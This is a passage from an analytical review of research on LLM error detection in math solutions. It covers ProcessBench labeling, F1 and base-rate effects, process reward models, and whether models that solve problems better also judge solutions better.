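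On these problems, a small model that gains 15 points through RLVR has mostly become more reliable at steps it could already perform sometimes. Besides planning and execution, Qin, Park and colleagues list a third skill, which is verifying a solution by finding and correcting its errors, but they did not measure it.

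## How error detection is measured, and how solving ability could help it

Much of the evidence on error detection comes from ProcessBench, the source of the tan 315° solution, so its labeling and scoring affect many of the results.

### The labels in ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters wrote the solutions. Some models start a new paragraph at every line and others almost never do, so Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divided the solutions again into steps of similar size. Zheng and colleagues then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

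The experts who marked the earliest wrong steps had doctoral-level mathematical training and access to reference solutions. They counted calculation mistakes, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing cases as errors. Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. In all, they discarded about 30% of the solutions. The solutions that are hardest to judge are therefore probably missing, and critics may do worse on unfiltered ones.

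Marking only the earliest error avoids having to decide whether the later steps that build on it are also wrong. One problem in the set asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). The fourth step uses the true rule that cos(−28°) = cos 28° and concludes that n = 28, when the right answer is 152. The experts marked the third step. Whether the fourth step is also wrong is debatable, because it applies a true rule to a false result.

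The table breaks down the 3,400 solutions. Solutions are "sound" if the experts found no error in them. The last column gives the share of flawed solutions on which the first three experts agreed.

| Source | Sound | Flawed, wrong answer | Flawed, right answer | Immediate agreement on flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 193 | 200 | 7 | 66.7% |
| MATH | 406 | 500 | 94 | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 339 | 500 | 161 | 52.8% |
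| Omni-MATH | 241 | 500 | 259 | 47.8% |

More than half of the solutions with right answers on Omni-MATH contain a wrong step, compared with 3.5% on GSM8K. Checking the final answer is therefore a much worse substitute for checking each step on hard problems than on easy ones. The experts also agreed less on harder problems, so some of the labels there may be wrong.

### F1 and base rates

Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which a critic names exactly the step that the experts marked, and let b be the share of sound solutions that it accepts. ProcessBench's main score is the harmonic mean of the two,

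F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A critic that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0, although the ordinary average of a and b is 0.5. A critic that finds fault with every solution has b = 0 and also scores 0. F1 is at most twice the smaller of a and b, so a critic can't make up for weakness on one kind of solution with strength on the other. Zheng and colleagues compute F1 separately for each of the four sources and average the results.

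Plain accuracy, the share of all solutions that the critic judges correctly, is a poor guide because it depends on the base rate, the share of solutions that are flawed. About 66% of the OlympiadBench solutions are flawed, but that share is a result of how Zheng and colleagues chose them. Flaws are much rarer in other settings. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 7.0% of the traces in one widely used synthetic dataset have flawed reasoning despite passing an answer check.

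The table shows the effect for two critics, using the accuracies on OlympiadBench that *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports. One is Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a general mathematics model prompted to find errors. The other is the paper's own GPRM-14B, a process reward model (PRM), which is a model trained to judge each step of a solution. The last two columns are calculated assuming that a and b stay the same when the base rate changes. All figures are percentages.

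| Critic | Flawed solutions (a) | Sound solutions (b) | F1 | Plain accuracy, 66% flawed | Plain accuracy, 7% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33.9 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 19.5 | 97.3 | 32.5 | 45.9 | 91.9 |
| GPRM-14B | 70.8 | 77.4 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 76.9 |

When 7% of the solutions are flawed, ranking the critics by accuracy reverses their F1 order and puts the critic that flags nothing first.

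F1 also ignores the base rate, which makes it good for comparing critics but not for judging how far to trust an alarm. If 70 of 1,000 solutions were flawed, GPRM-14B would wrongly flag about 210 of the 930 sound ones. Even if it flagged all 70 flawed ones, three quarters of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable to a developer with plenty of training data to spare, but it would be unworkable for a teacher marking homework.

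Some researchers use the name F1 for a different measure, and its scores are not comparable with those from the original. Wu and colleagues calculate it as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted solutions that are sound) and recall (the share of sound solutions that the critic accepts). A critic that accepts all of ProcessBench has a recall of 100% and a precision of 35%, so it scores about 51 on this measure and 0 on the original one.

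### The best scores so far

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had the highest F1 in the original paper, from December 2024, at 87.9. Its scores ranged from 93.2 on GSM8K to 82.4 on Omni-MATH. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested newer models with extended reasoning switched on. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1. The best PRM in that comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. GPRM-14B, from November 2026, reached 75.8 with a fifth as many parameters.

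None of these newer models beat o1-mini, although they are much stronger at mathematics. These results aren't enough to conclude that o1-mini is the better critic, because the two teams ran separate tests, each with a single attempt per solution for the closed models. Errors in the labels also keep the highest achievable score below 100, by an unknown amount. Differences of a few points near the top of this benchmark probably don't mean much.

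Scores are much lower outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues built a similar test from 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic, with an average of 13.7 steps each. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 64.4 and the best PRM 37.4. Critics also failed in different ways. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the real error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions and missed the real error in 18.1%. For the best PRM, the figures were 16.6% and 56.7%. F1 does not distinguish between these failures, although false alarms waste the user's time and missed errors give false reassurance.

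### Verdicts, first errors and whole chains

A verdict is a judgement of whether a whole solution is correct. It is enough for discarding bad training examples, but a tutor also needs the location of the error, as does a program that goes back to the last correct step and tries again.

Judging whether a solution contains an error is considerably easier than locating the error. Wu and colleagues scored the same judgements on ProcessBench by three standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 84.7% when it had to name the exact step, 90.4% when a neighbouring step also counted, and 96.2% when flagging any step of a flawed solution counted. So the model often flagged a flawed solution, perhaps by guessing, without finding the error. On Wu and colleagues' own test, which uses summaries of long traces by stronger models, the exact score was 57.9% and the score for flagging any step was 75.6%. They think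 ProcessBench has become too easy for judging whether a solution is flawed, because its solutions come from older models that make more elementary mistakes.

Guessing sometimes locates the first error in a flawed solution, so the baseline for this task is above zero. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), guesses based only on a step's position found the first error in 19% to 23% of flawed ProcessBench solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, which read the solutions, found it in 52% of flawed GSM8K solutions but only 33% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, about ten points better than guessing.

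An error often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. In the cosine solution, the clearest sign of an error is the answer, since cos 28° is positive and cos 568° is negative, but the cause is the false identity. A critic that starts from a suspicious result still has to trace it back to the cause. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a method that explicitly separates the step where an error appears from the step that caused it. With each of four underlying models, it located 3 to 10 points more errors in flawed GSM8K solutions than a rival method did.

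Full-chain annotation labels every step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) does this for 200 proofs that leading models wrote for 80 problems at the level of mathematical Olympiads and the Putnam, a contest for university students. It counts any step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, so both the third and fourth steps of the cosine solution are wrong. A critic that names only the third has a precision of 100%, because the one step it flags is wrong, and a recall of 50%, because it found one of the two wrong steps. The same critic gets full marks on ProcessBench, where it only has to find the first wrong step.

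Labelling every step brings back the base-rate problem, because most steps are correct. If a ten-step solution contains one error, a critic that accepts every step labels 90% of them correctly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on the work of models that use tools, therefore reports accuracy over all steps and accuracy on the first error separately. From an easier set of questions to a harder one, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy over all steps fell from 76.7% to 73.8%, while its accuracy on the first error fell from 70.0% to 53.2%.

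Neither kind of label deals well with errors that the solver later corrects. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, point out that the human labels in PRM800K, a popular training set for PRMs, stop at the first error, so they contain no record of recovery. Their own PRM estimates two probabilities at each step: α, the chance that the step breaks a valid argument, and β, the chance that it repairs a broken one. If g is the probability that the argument is valid so far, then

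new g = g(1 − α) + (1 − g)β.

If g is 1 and a doubtful step has α = 0.9, g falls to 0.1. If a later step has β = 0.8 and α = 0, g rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. A critic that looks only for the first error would still reject the solution.

In the GPRM experiments, a critic that saw only the steps up to the one it was judging named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases. When it could also read the later steps, the rate fell to 15.7%, largely because it stopped treating useful detours as errors.

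### A critic that solves the problem itself

Solving ability can help a critic most directly if the critic solves the problem itself and compares final answers. In an illustrative model, the critic accepts a solution if the two answers agree, though real critics can do more than this. Let p be the probability that the critic reaches the right answer, and let q be the probability that, when its own answer is wrong, it matches the wrong answer in the given solution.

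It accepts a right answer with probability p. It rejects a wrong answer if it solves the problem, or if it makes a mistake that leads to some other answer, so the probability of rejection is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q(1 − p).

With q = 0.2, a critic with p = 0.6 rejects 92% of wrong answers and accepts 60% of right ones, while a critic with p = 0.9 rejects 98% and accepts 90%. Each ten-point gain in solving accuracy raises the acceptance of right answers by ten points but the rejection of wrong ones by only two. A weak solver already rejects most wrong answers because its own mistakes rarely match them, so better solving mainly reduces how often it rejects right answers.

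Better solving makes this critic worse at catching errors in solutions like the one for tan 315°, which reaches −1 through two cancelling sign errors. The critic rejects such a solution only if its own answer is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. It rejects 40% of them at p = 0.6 and 10% at p = 0.9. These rejections are accidental, and the critic never identifies the faulty steps.

At q = 0.2, better solving lowers the share of flawed solutions that the critic rejects whenever flawed solutions with right answers number more than a fifth of those with wrong answers. In ProcessBench, the GSM8K problems have 7 flawed solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong ones, so the share rises from 90% at p = 0.6 to 95% at p = 0.9. The Omni-MATH problems have 259 and 500, so the share falls from 74% to 68%. The same improvement in solving would look like better error detection on the easy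 GSM8K problems and worse error detection on the hard Omni-MATH ones.

Wu and colleagues' experiments partly test whether real critics work this way. They ran each critic with and without the reference answers, which in effect make a critic a perfect solver. A critic that only compared answers would give the right verdict on about 85% of ProcessBench, missing only the flawed solutions with right answers. With the reference answers, gpt-oss-120b scored 95.7% on verdicts, so it must have been checking the steps as well. Without them it scored 96.2%, so the answers did not help it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was distilled from DeepSeek's R1, fell from 93.3% without the answers to 87.4% with them. One possible explanation is that it checked the steps less carefully when the answers matched. On Wu and colleagues' harder test, however, the reference answers improved most critics' verdicts.

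The value of q depends on who wrote the solution. If the critic judges its own work, the problems it got wrong are the ones it finds hard, and it is likely to repeat the same mistake. Suppose its chance of solving such a problem on a fresh attempt is 0.3, and q is 0.6. It then rejects its own wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, compared with 0.98 for the strong critic above. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found a model gains less from checking itself the more alike the solver and the critic are. Its method therefore has three different models answer each problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. Each model then trains on what it wrote itself, and more strongly if its answer did little to predict the final one. ProcessBench mostly tests critics on other models' solutions, but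 Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the critics tested, wrote 254 of the 3,400.

Solving practice could also teach a critic the facts and procedures that individual steps rely on. Zheng and colleagues print a critique that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, wrote of the cosine solution. The model tested the claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) with θ = 30°. Since cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2, the claim is false, and the model identified the third step as the error without working out that n should be 152. A model could learn to test identities this way while solving problems, but only if its training leads it to check claims as well as use them.

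### Is checking easier than solving?

People have long argued that checking a chain of reasoning is easier than finding one. If a solution takes eight steps and each step has five plausible moves, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible chains. A solver that cannot tell which moves are better has to search among them, while a critic only has to read eight steps. Feng and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that shallow or low-precision transformers, the type of network behind language models, can often verify a result, whereas planning a long solution takes more computation.

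Finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start, is a standard example of a problem that seems harder to solve than to check. To check a proposed route, one confirms that each consecutive pair of points is linked, that no point repeats and that none is missing. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a route in every network that has one, and none exists unless P = NP, the unproved claim that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

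Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a language model can judge answers without being able to produce them, even when its judgements come from the same probabilities that it uses to write. They score a response y to a prompt x by

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the model's probability before training, π is its probability afterwards and β is a positive constant. A response scores well if training has made it more likely. One might expect that a model which gives every correct response a high score would also have to start producing correct responses.

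A model can separate correct responses from incorrect ones perfectly and still almost never solve the problem. A model is a verifier with margin δ if every correct response scores at least δ more than every incorrect one. By a theorem, such a verifier can exist even if its total probability of producing a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times what it was before training. One way to build it is to multiply the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every correct response then scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one. If the model originally had a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly and δ/β is 2, its chance is now at most 7.4 in a billion.

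Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B, a small language model. Each training example described a network and gave two orderings of its points, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. After training, the model picked the cycle in 99.3% of pairs from new networks. When asked to write a cycle itself, it failed on every network, including those in its training set.

The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that ordinary training will find one. The experiment found one for a single task in which correctness has a simple, exact definition. The model only had to choose between two candidates, so guessing would have been right half the time, and it never had to say where a bad route fails. It learned to check from labelled pairs, so the result doesn't suggest that learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check solutions. The theorem also doesn't address whether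 a model could solve problems without being able to check them.

The argument about search also assumes that every step is written out, that the critic can judge each one separately, and that a chain of valid steps adds up to a valid solution. Written mathematics often skips steps, and a missing case is an error that no single step contains. The argument leaves out the critic's mistakes as well. If a critic wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, it accepts a sound nine-step solution 76% of the time and a fourteen-step one 65% of the time.

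ProcessBench's annotators had the same difficulty. They only had to inspect finished solutions, but they told Zheng and colleagues that they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, and this made their labeling slower and less reliable. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions. For these experts, at least, checking a hard solution depended on knowing how to solve the problem.

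## Whether better solvers find more errors

ProcessBench's annotators hesitated over solutions to problems they were unsure how to solve. If models are like them, the models that solve more problems should also find more errors. The simplest test is to compare already trained models' scores on the two tasks. This can show that the two skills are correlated but not that one produces the other, because models that solve more problems usually also differ in size, age and training data.

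### Verdicts from 37 models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, made the widest comparison, testing 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, AIME, science questions, general knowledge and three sets of generated puzzles. Each model answered the questions as a solver. As a critic, it judged whether some model's response to a question was correct, without having to locate an error. A response counted as correct if its final answer was right, so a critic that rejected the tan 315° solution would have been marked wrong.

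Lu and colleagues also measured how much a critic helps a solver. Suppose the solver keeps writing solutions until the critic accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of accepted answers that are right approaches the critic's precision. The verifier gain is the improvement over the solver working alone:

gain = precision − s, where precision = s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f).

Here s is the share of the solver's answers that are right, t is the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If s = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the precision is 0.54/0.66, or about 82%, and the gain is 22 points. If f rises to 0.9, the critic accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate and the gain is zero.

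The base rate makes plain accuracy misleading here too. When the solver is right 95% of the time, a critic that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.3) is 89% accurate, while one that accepts everything is 95% accurate. Yet only the first raises the solver's accuracy, by 3.3 points.

The formula pools all the problems, although extra attempts don't help with a problem that the solver never gets right. Lu and colleagues tested it by running the procedure with 144 solver-critic pairs. The measured gains tracked the calculated ones, more closely with ten attempts per problem than with three.

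Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts. Larger models consistently accepted more right answers but did not consistently accept fewer wrong ones, and in some families they accepted more wrong answers. The solve-and-compare model in the previous section predicts roughly this pattern, because a better solver mainly rejects fewer right answers.

Whether a model accepted a wrong answer also depended on which model wrote it. Better solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families, but more of their own and more from other models in their family. Critics helped solvers from other families the most and themselves the least. Better solvers gained no more from checking their own work than worse solvers did.

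Part of that last result is arithmetic, because the gain can't exceed 1 − s. A model that solves 90% of the problems can gain at most 10 points from checking itself, while a model that solves half of them could gain 50. Critics of other families' answers all judge about the same pool, so the maximum gain is about the same for better and worse critics. The rise in f is stronger evidence, because f doesn't depend on how many wrong answers there are. But f does depend on which wrong answers remain, and a strong solver's remaining mistakes are on problems it would probably get wrong again.

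Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, that some models already check their work while solving. They searched the solvers' responses for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of responses from the Qwen3 models and 73% from a family of Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases don't prove that a model checked its work, and Lippmann and Yang's templated traces contained many of them by design.

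To test whether critics favour answers like their own, Lu and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar two models' solutions were. Critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within and across model families. This fits the idea that similar models make the same mistakes. However, strong models may also write similar solutions, and their mistakes are harder for any critic to catch.

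In *Hard2Verify*, three leading models of 2025 judged their own and one another's Olympiad proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini's proofs than in those of the other two models. Gemini's errors were evidently hard to spot, so its poor record on its own work can't all come from bias towards itself.

Reasoning training in the Qwen families had a similar effect to greater solving ability. It lowered the gains from self-checking and raised the gains from checking other families' answers. However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training on solving alone did little to improve how well models judged other models' solutions.

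The gains also varied by task, and were larger on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, but a critic has to know the relevant fact to judge the answer to a factual question. A model that can't answer a factual question is therefore unlikely to be much use for checking other answers to it.

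### Writing proofs and judging them

Checking the final answer is a crude way to judge a proof. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on proofs in university mathematics in July 2026. The models wrote proofs for 200 undergraduate problems and 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and they also acted as critics, judging 888 model-written proofs that experts had graded.

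The experts read each proof in full and sorted its errors into fatal errors, which break the argument, and recoverable errors, which need only a small correction. They recorded the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. *Hard2Verify* instead marks every step as right or wrong.

One example is a flawed proof that, among smooth closed curves enclosing the same area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 uses a curvature formula with the wrong sign convention, which is a recoverable error. Step 9 makes a fatal error by concluding that the circle is shortest without proving that a shortest curve exists. The proof has shown only that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle. If only the first error is labeled, a critic that objects to the sign but misses the error in step 9 would get full marks.

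Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each critic's explanation with the experts' notes. A critic that rejected a flawed proof got full marks for finding all the relevant errors, 0.75 for finding the main one, and 0.5 for rejecting the proof without a good reason. The table gives results for five models, and its first two columns show the share of proof-writing tasks each model completed successfully. The F1 score combines the critic's marks on sound and flawed proofs and takes its explanations into account.

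| Model | Undergraduate proofs | Doctoral proofs | Flawed proofs rejected | Marks on flawed proofs | Sound proofs accepted | Critic F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 48.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 78.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 96.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 78.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 82.5 | 63.3 |
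| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 95.2 | 47.9 |

GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote far more successful proofs than GLM-5.2 but was barely better at critiquing proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was second-best at writing undergraduate proofs, yet it rejected about as few flawed proofs as gpt-oss-120b, which could hardly write a doctoral proof.

Kong and colleagues compared writing proofs with judging them on 31 doctoral problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, with 91 proofs to judge. Proof-writing scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with critic F1, 0.78 with scores for judging flawed proofs, and −0.49 with scores for judging sound ones. They conclude that skill at writing proofs goes with skill at rejecting bad ones, but doesn't predict a critic's overall quality.

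Those two correlations may largely reflect strictness. A critic that demands more detail will reject more flawed proofs and also more sound ones, whether or not it understands them better. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted only 53% of the sound proofs among the 91. Kong and colleagues examined the 95 sound proofs it rejected among all 888 and judged 94 of those rejections too strict. The model had often objected to conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation.

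The labels make this harder to judge. A proof with a single recoverable error counts as flawed, so a critic can be marked wrong for sensibly ignoring a slip in notation. It is also marked wrong for flagging a harmless omission. The experts had to decide which flaws counted, and other experts might decide differently.

The low correlation of 0.21 also comes from a small sample. Across the whole benchmark, the rank correlation between proof-writing scores and critic F1 is 0.60 for undergraduate proofs and about 0.75 for doctoral ones. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.8 raises the undergraduate correlation to 0.82. With eleven models, all of these numbers are imprecise, but the whole benchmark shows a fairly clear link between writing proofs and judging them, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the one large exception.

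The proof-writing scores come from an automatic critic that Kong and colleagues trained on expert judgements. On 94 proofs held back from its training, it accepted 79% of the sound ones and rejected 85% of the flawed ones. At those rates, a model that wrote perfect proofs would score 79 and one that always failed would score 15. Since gpt-oss-120b scored 2.2 on the doctoral problems, the critic must accept ordinary bad proofs less often than the deliberately difficult ones in the test. Large differences between models are probably real, but the 0.3-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the lower setting of GPT-5.5 on undergraduate proofs is too small to be meaningful.

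Kong and colleagues also compared the errors that GPT-5.5-xhigh made with those it missed. Only 2 of its 94 failed proofs failed because of structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. As a critic, it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors and 74 with reasoning errors. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that a model that avoids an error may still miss it in someone else's proof. That seems right, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. Many of the proofs it judged came from weaker models that make structural errors more often, and the researchers had deliberately kept the ones whose errors were hard to see.

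Conversely, a model can make an error that it knows enough to detect. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a small formal language that a program can check line by line. The models often wrote faulty inferences that they rejected when shown the same inferences in isolation. A model writing a proof has to keep track of a plan and many earlier lines at once, but to check one inference it only has to decide whether that inference holds.

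### A strong solver that could not locate errors

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models solutions that all contained an error and asked for the first wrong step. They used 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to competition problems from PRM800K.

Each model was tested under three conditions. In the first, it was given only the problem and the flawed solution. In the second, it was also given a correct reference solution, so it didn't need to solve the problem itself. In the third, it used the reference to correct the flawed solution, changing only what was wrong, and then compared the flawed version with its correction. This was meant to make step-by-step comparison easier, since a reference solution may take a different route from the flawed one.

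The table gives the results on the competition problems, in per cent. Picking a step at random succeeded 9.5% of the time.

| Model | Solved the problem | Located error, no reference | Located error, with reference | Located error, with own correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.2 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
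| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 85.4 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 87.3 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Among the five weaker solvers, models that solve more problems also locate more errors, with one tiny exception. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the best solver of the six, does about as badly as the weakest, although Llama 3 70B scored lower both with and without a reference. On the grade-school problems, Qwen did worse with extra help. It located 45.0% of the errors with no reference, 30.4% with the reference and 19.1% with its own correction, which is about the same as guessing. The other five models reached 61% to 65% with their own corrections.

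Srivatsa and colleagues read its corrections to find out why. The model often left the first wrong step unchanged and added false deductions later so that the solution still ended with the reference answer. In one case the later steps gave several contradictory values for x, although the model had solved the same step correctly when it worked on the problem alone. For the cosine problem in the previous section, this would mean keeping the false claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and then altering a later line to get n = 152.

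A correction that repeats the wrong step is worse than none, because the prompt presented it as the expected answer. When the model compared the two versions, the wrong step matched and looked fine. In a sample that people checked by hand, about 70% of Qwen2.5-Math-72B's corrections were right, compared with at least 93% for each of the other models.

Srivatsa and colleagues point out that the model's developers tuned it for solving problems, while LearnLM's developers tuned theirs for teaching, which includes finding mistakes. The behaviour fits that explanation, since a model that has mostly learned to reach the right answer may treat a correction as another chance to reach it, whichever line it changes. The previous section described something similar in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose verdicts got worse when it saw the reference answers. However, one unusual model can't establish that training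 for solving harms error location, especially as Llama and GPT-4o differ from it in many other ways.

The test also gave the models little chance to reason, because they had to answer with only the number of the first wrong step. Models that work through problems in writing, as mathematics models do, may need to do the same to judge a solution. Some of the low scores in the table could come from this restriction.

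Srivatsa and colleagues also tested whether a model was better at locating an error when it had solved that particular problem. They used the φ coefficient, which is 1 if two yes-or-no outcomes always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 36 combinations of model, dataset and condition, φ ranged from −0.07 to 0.13. They also used a statistical model to predict which errors the language models would locate. Whether the language model had solved the problem accounted for 1.1% of the predictive weight, while the similarity between the reference solution and the flawed one up to the error accounted for 17.9%.

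When a model solves most problems, φ can be small even when the difference in error detection between solved and unsolved problems is noticeable. Qwen2.5-Math-72B had a φ of 0.13 on the grade-school problems without a reference, where it located about 48% of the errors in problems it had solved and 30% in the others. Among the other models in that condition, the difference ranged from 16 percentage points in favour of solved problems to about 4 points in favour of unsolved ones.

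### The same problem, solved and assessed

Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger link between solving and assessing. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both tasks, using 400 GSM8K and 400 MATH items from ProcessBench. The table shows averages over three runs, in per cent.

| Model and source | Problems solved | Assessed correctly if solved | Assessed correctly if not solved | Flawed solutions assessed correctly | Sound solutions assessed correctly |
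|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 94.9 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 97.4 | 50.2 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 29.8 | 61.5 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5, MATH | 30.5 | 70.5 | 24.6 | 7.4 | 87.4 |

In every comparison, models assessed solutions better when they had solved the problem. The differences range from 34 to 46 points, and all are statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that solving problems and assessing solutions are overlapping skills, but caution that easier problems could raise both scores.

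Two columns in the results are hard to believe. GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, whereas Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 44.4% on Vals AI's sample of MATH. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, but MATH answers include fractions, roots and algebraic expressions, which can be written in several forms. A scoring program that accepts only one form would mark many right answers wrong. One problem that GPT-4 supposedly failed asks for 1/a + 1/b, given that a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42, and the answer is 21/43. GPT-4 may have made a mistake, or it may have written the fraction in a form that the program didn't recognise. If such cases were common, many problems in the "not solved" column were actually solved.

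Both models located the first error in less than 5% of the flawed GSM8K solutions. Guesses based only on a step's position score around 20%, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 52%. A score well below guessing usually means there is a systematic problem. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 found the exact first error in 63% of flawed Olympiad proofs.

Step numbering is the likely cause. ProcessBench counts steps from 0, so the faulty third step in the tan 315° solution is labelled 2. GPT-4 quoted that step's false claim about signs and correctly explained why it is false, but received no marks because it called it step 3. A critic that always counted from 1 would fail on nearly every flawed solution but lose nothing on sound ones, because reporting no error requires no counting. The last two columns show almost exactly this pattern. Zhang and colleagues recognise that their scoring is strict about nearby steps, but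 they attribute the low scores mainly to the difficulty of locating errors.

If a model earns almost no marks on flawed solutions, its score on any group of problems depends mostly on how many of them come with sound solutions. Models wrote the ProcessBench solutions, and they make fewer errors on easy problems. The problems that GPT-5 solved are likely to be easier than the ones it failed, and so to come with a higher share of sound solutions. GPT-5 would then score higher on them even if solving a problem did not help it assess the solution.

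The published figures show that this happened to some extent. On MATH, GPT-5 solved about 122 of the 400 problems and correctly assessed the solutions that came with about 86 of them. It located errors in only about 18 flawed solutions across the whole set, so at least 68 of those 86 solutions must have been sound. More than half of the problems it solved therefore came with sound solutions, compared with less than a third of the others.

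The mix of sound and flawed solutions could even explain the entire gap. Suppose GPT-5 assessed 87.4% of sound solutions and 7.4% of flawed ones correctly, whether or not it had solved the problem. It would still score 70.5% on the problems it solved and 24.6% on the rest if 79% of the solved problems and 22% of the rest came with sound solutions. The real difference in the mix may be smaller than this very large one, in which case some of the association would remain. Zhang and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can count the sound solutions in each group. GSM8K offers little data for this comparison, because GPT-5 failed only about ten of its problems.

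Srivatsa and colleagues' results support the explanation based on the mix of sound and flawed solutions. All of their solutions were flawed, so a model couldn't gain marks by accepting sound ones, and the link between solving a problem and assessing its solution was weak. However, their study also has a weakness, because the models couldn't write out their reasoning. A better test would use only flawed solutions, let the critic reason at length, and allow for different ways of numbering the steps.

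### Checking steps and writing them

The results on Olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify* seem more hopeful. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged every step of their own proofs. For each proof, the solve rate is the share of steps that human experts found correct, and the verification rate is the share of steps on which the model's judgement matched the experts'. The verification rate was higher than the solve rate for nearly every problem. *Hard2Verify* concludes that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that critics may not need to be as capable as the models they supervise.

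The verification rate and the solve rate aren't comparable, because a critic that accepts every step has a verification rate equal to the solve rate. If 7 of 10 steps are correct, it agrees with the experts on those 7. Checking therefore looks easier than solving for any model that does even slightly better than accepting every step.

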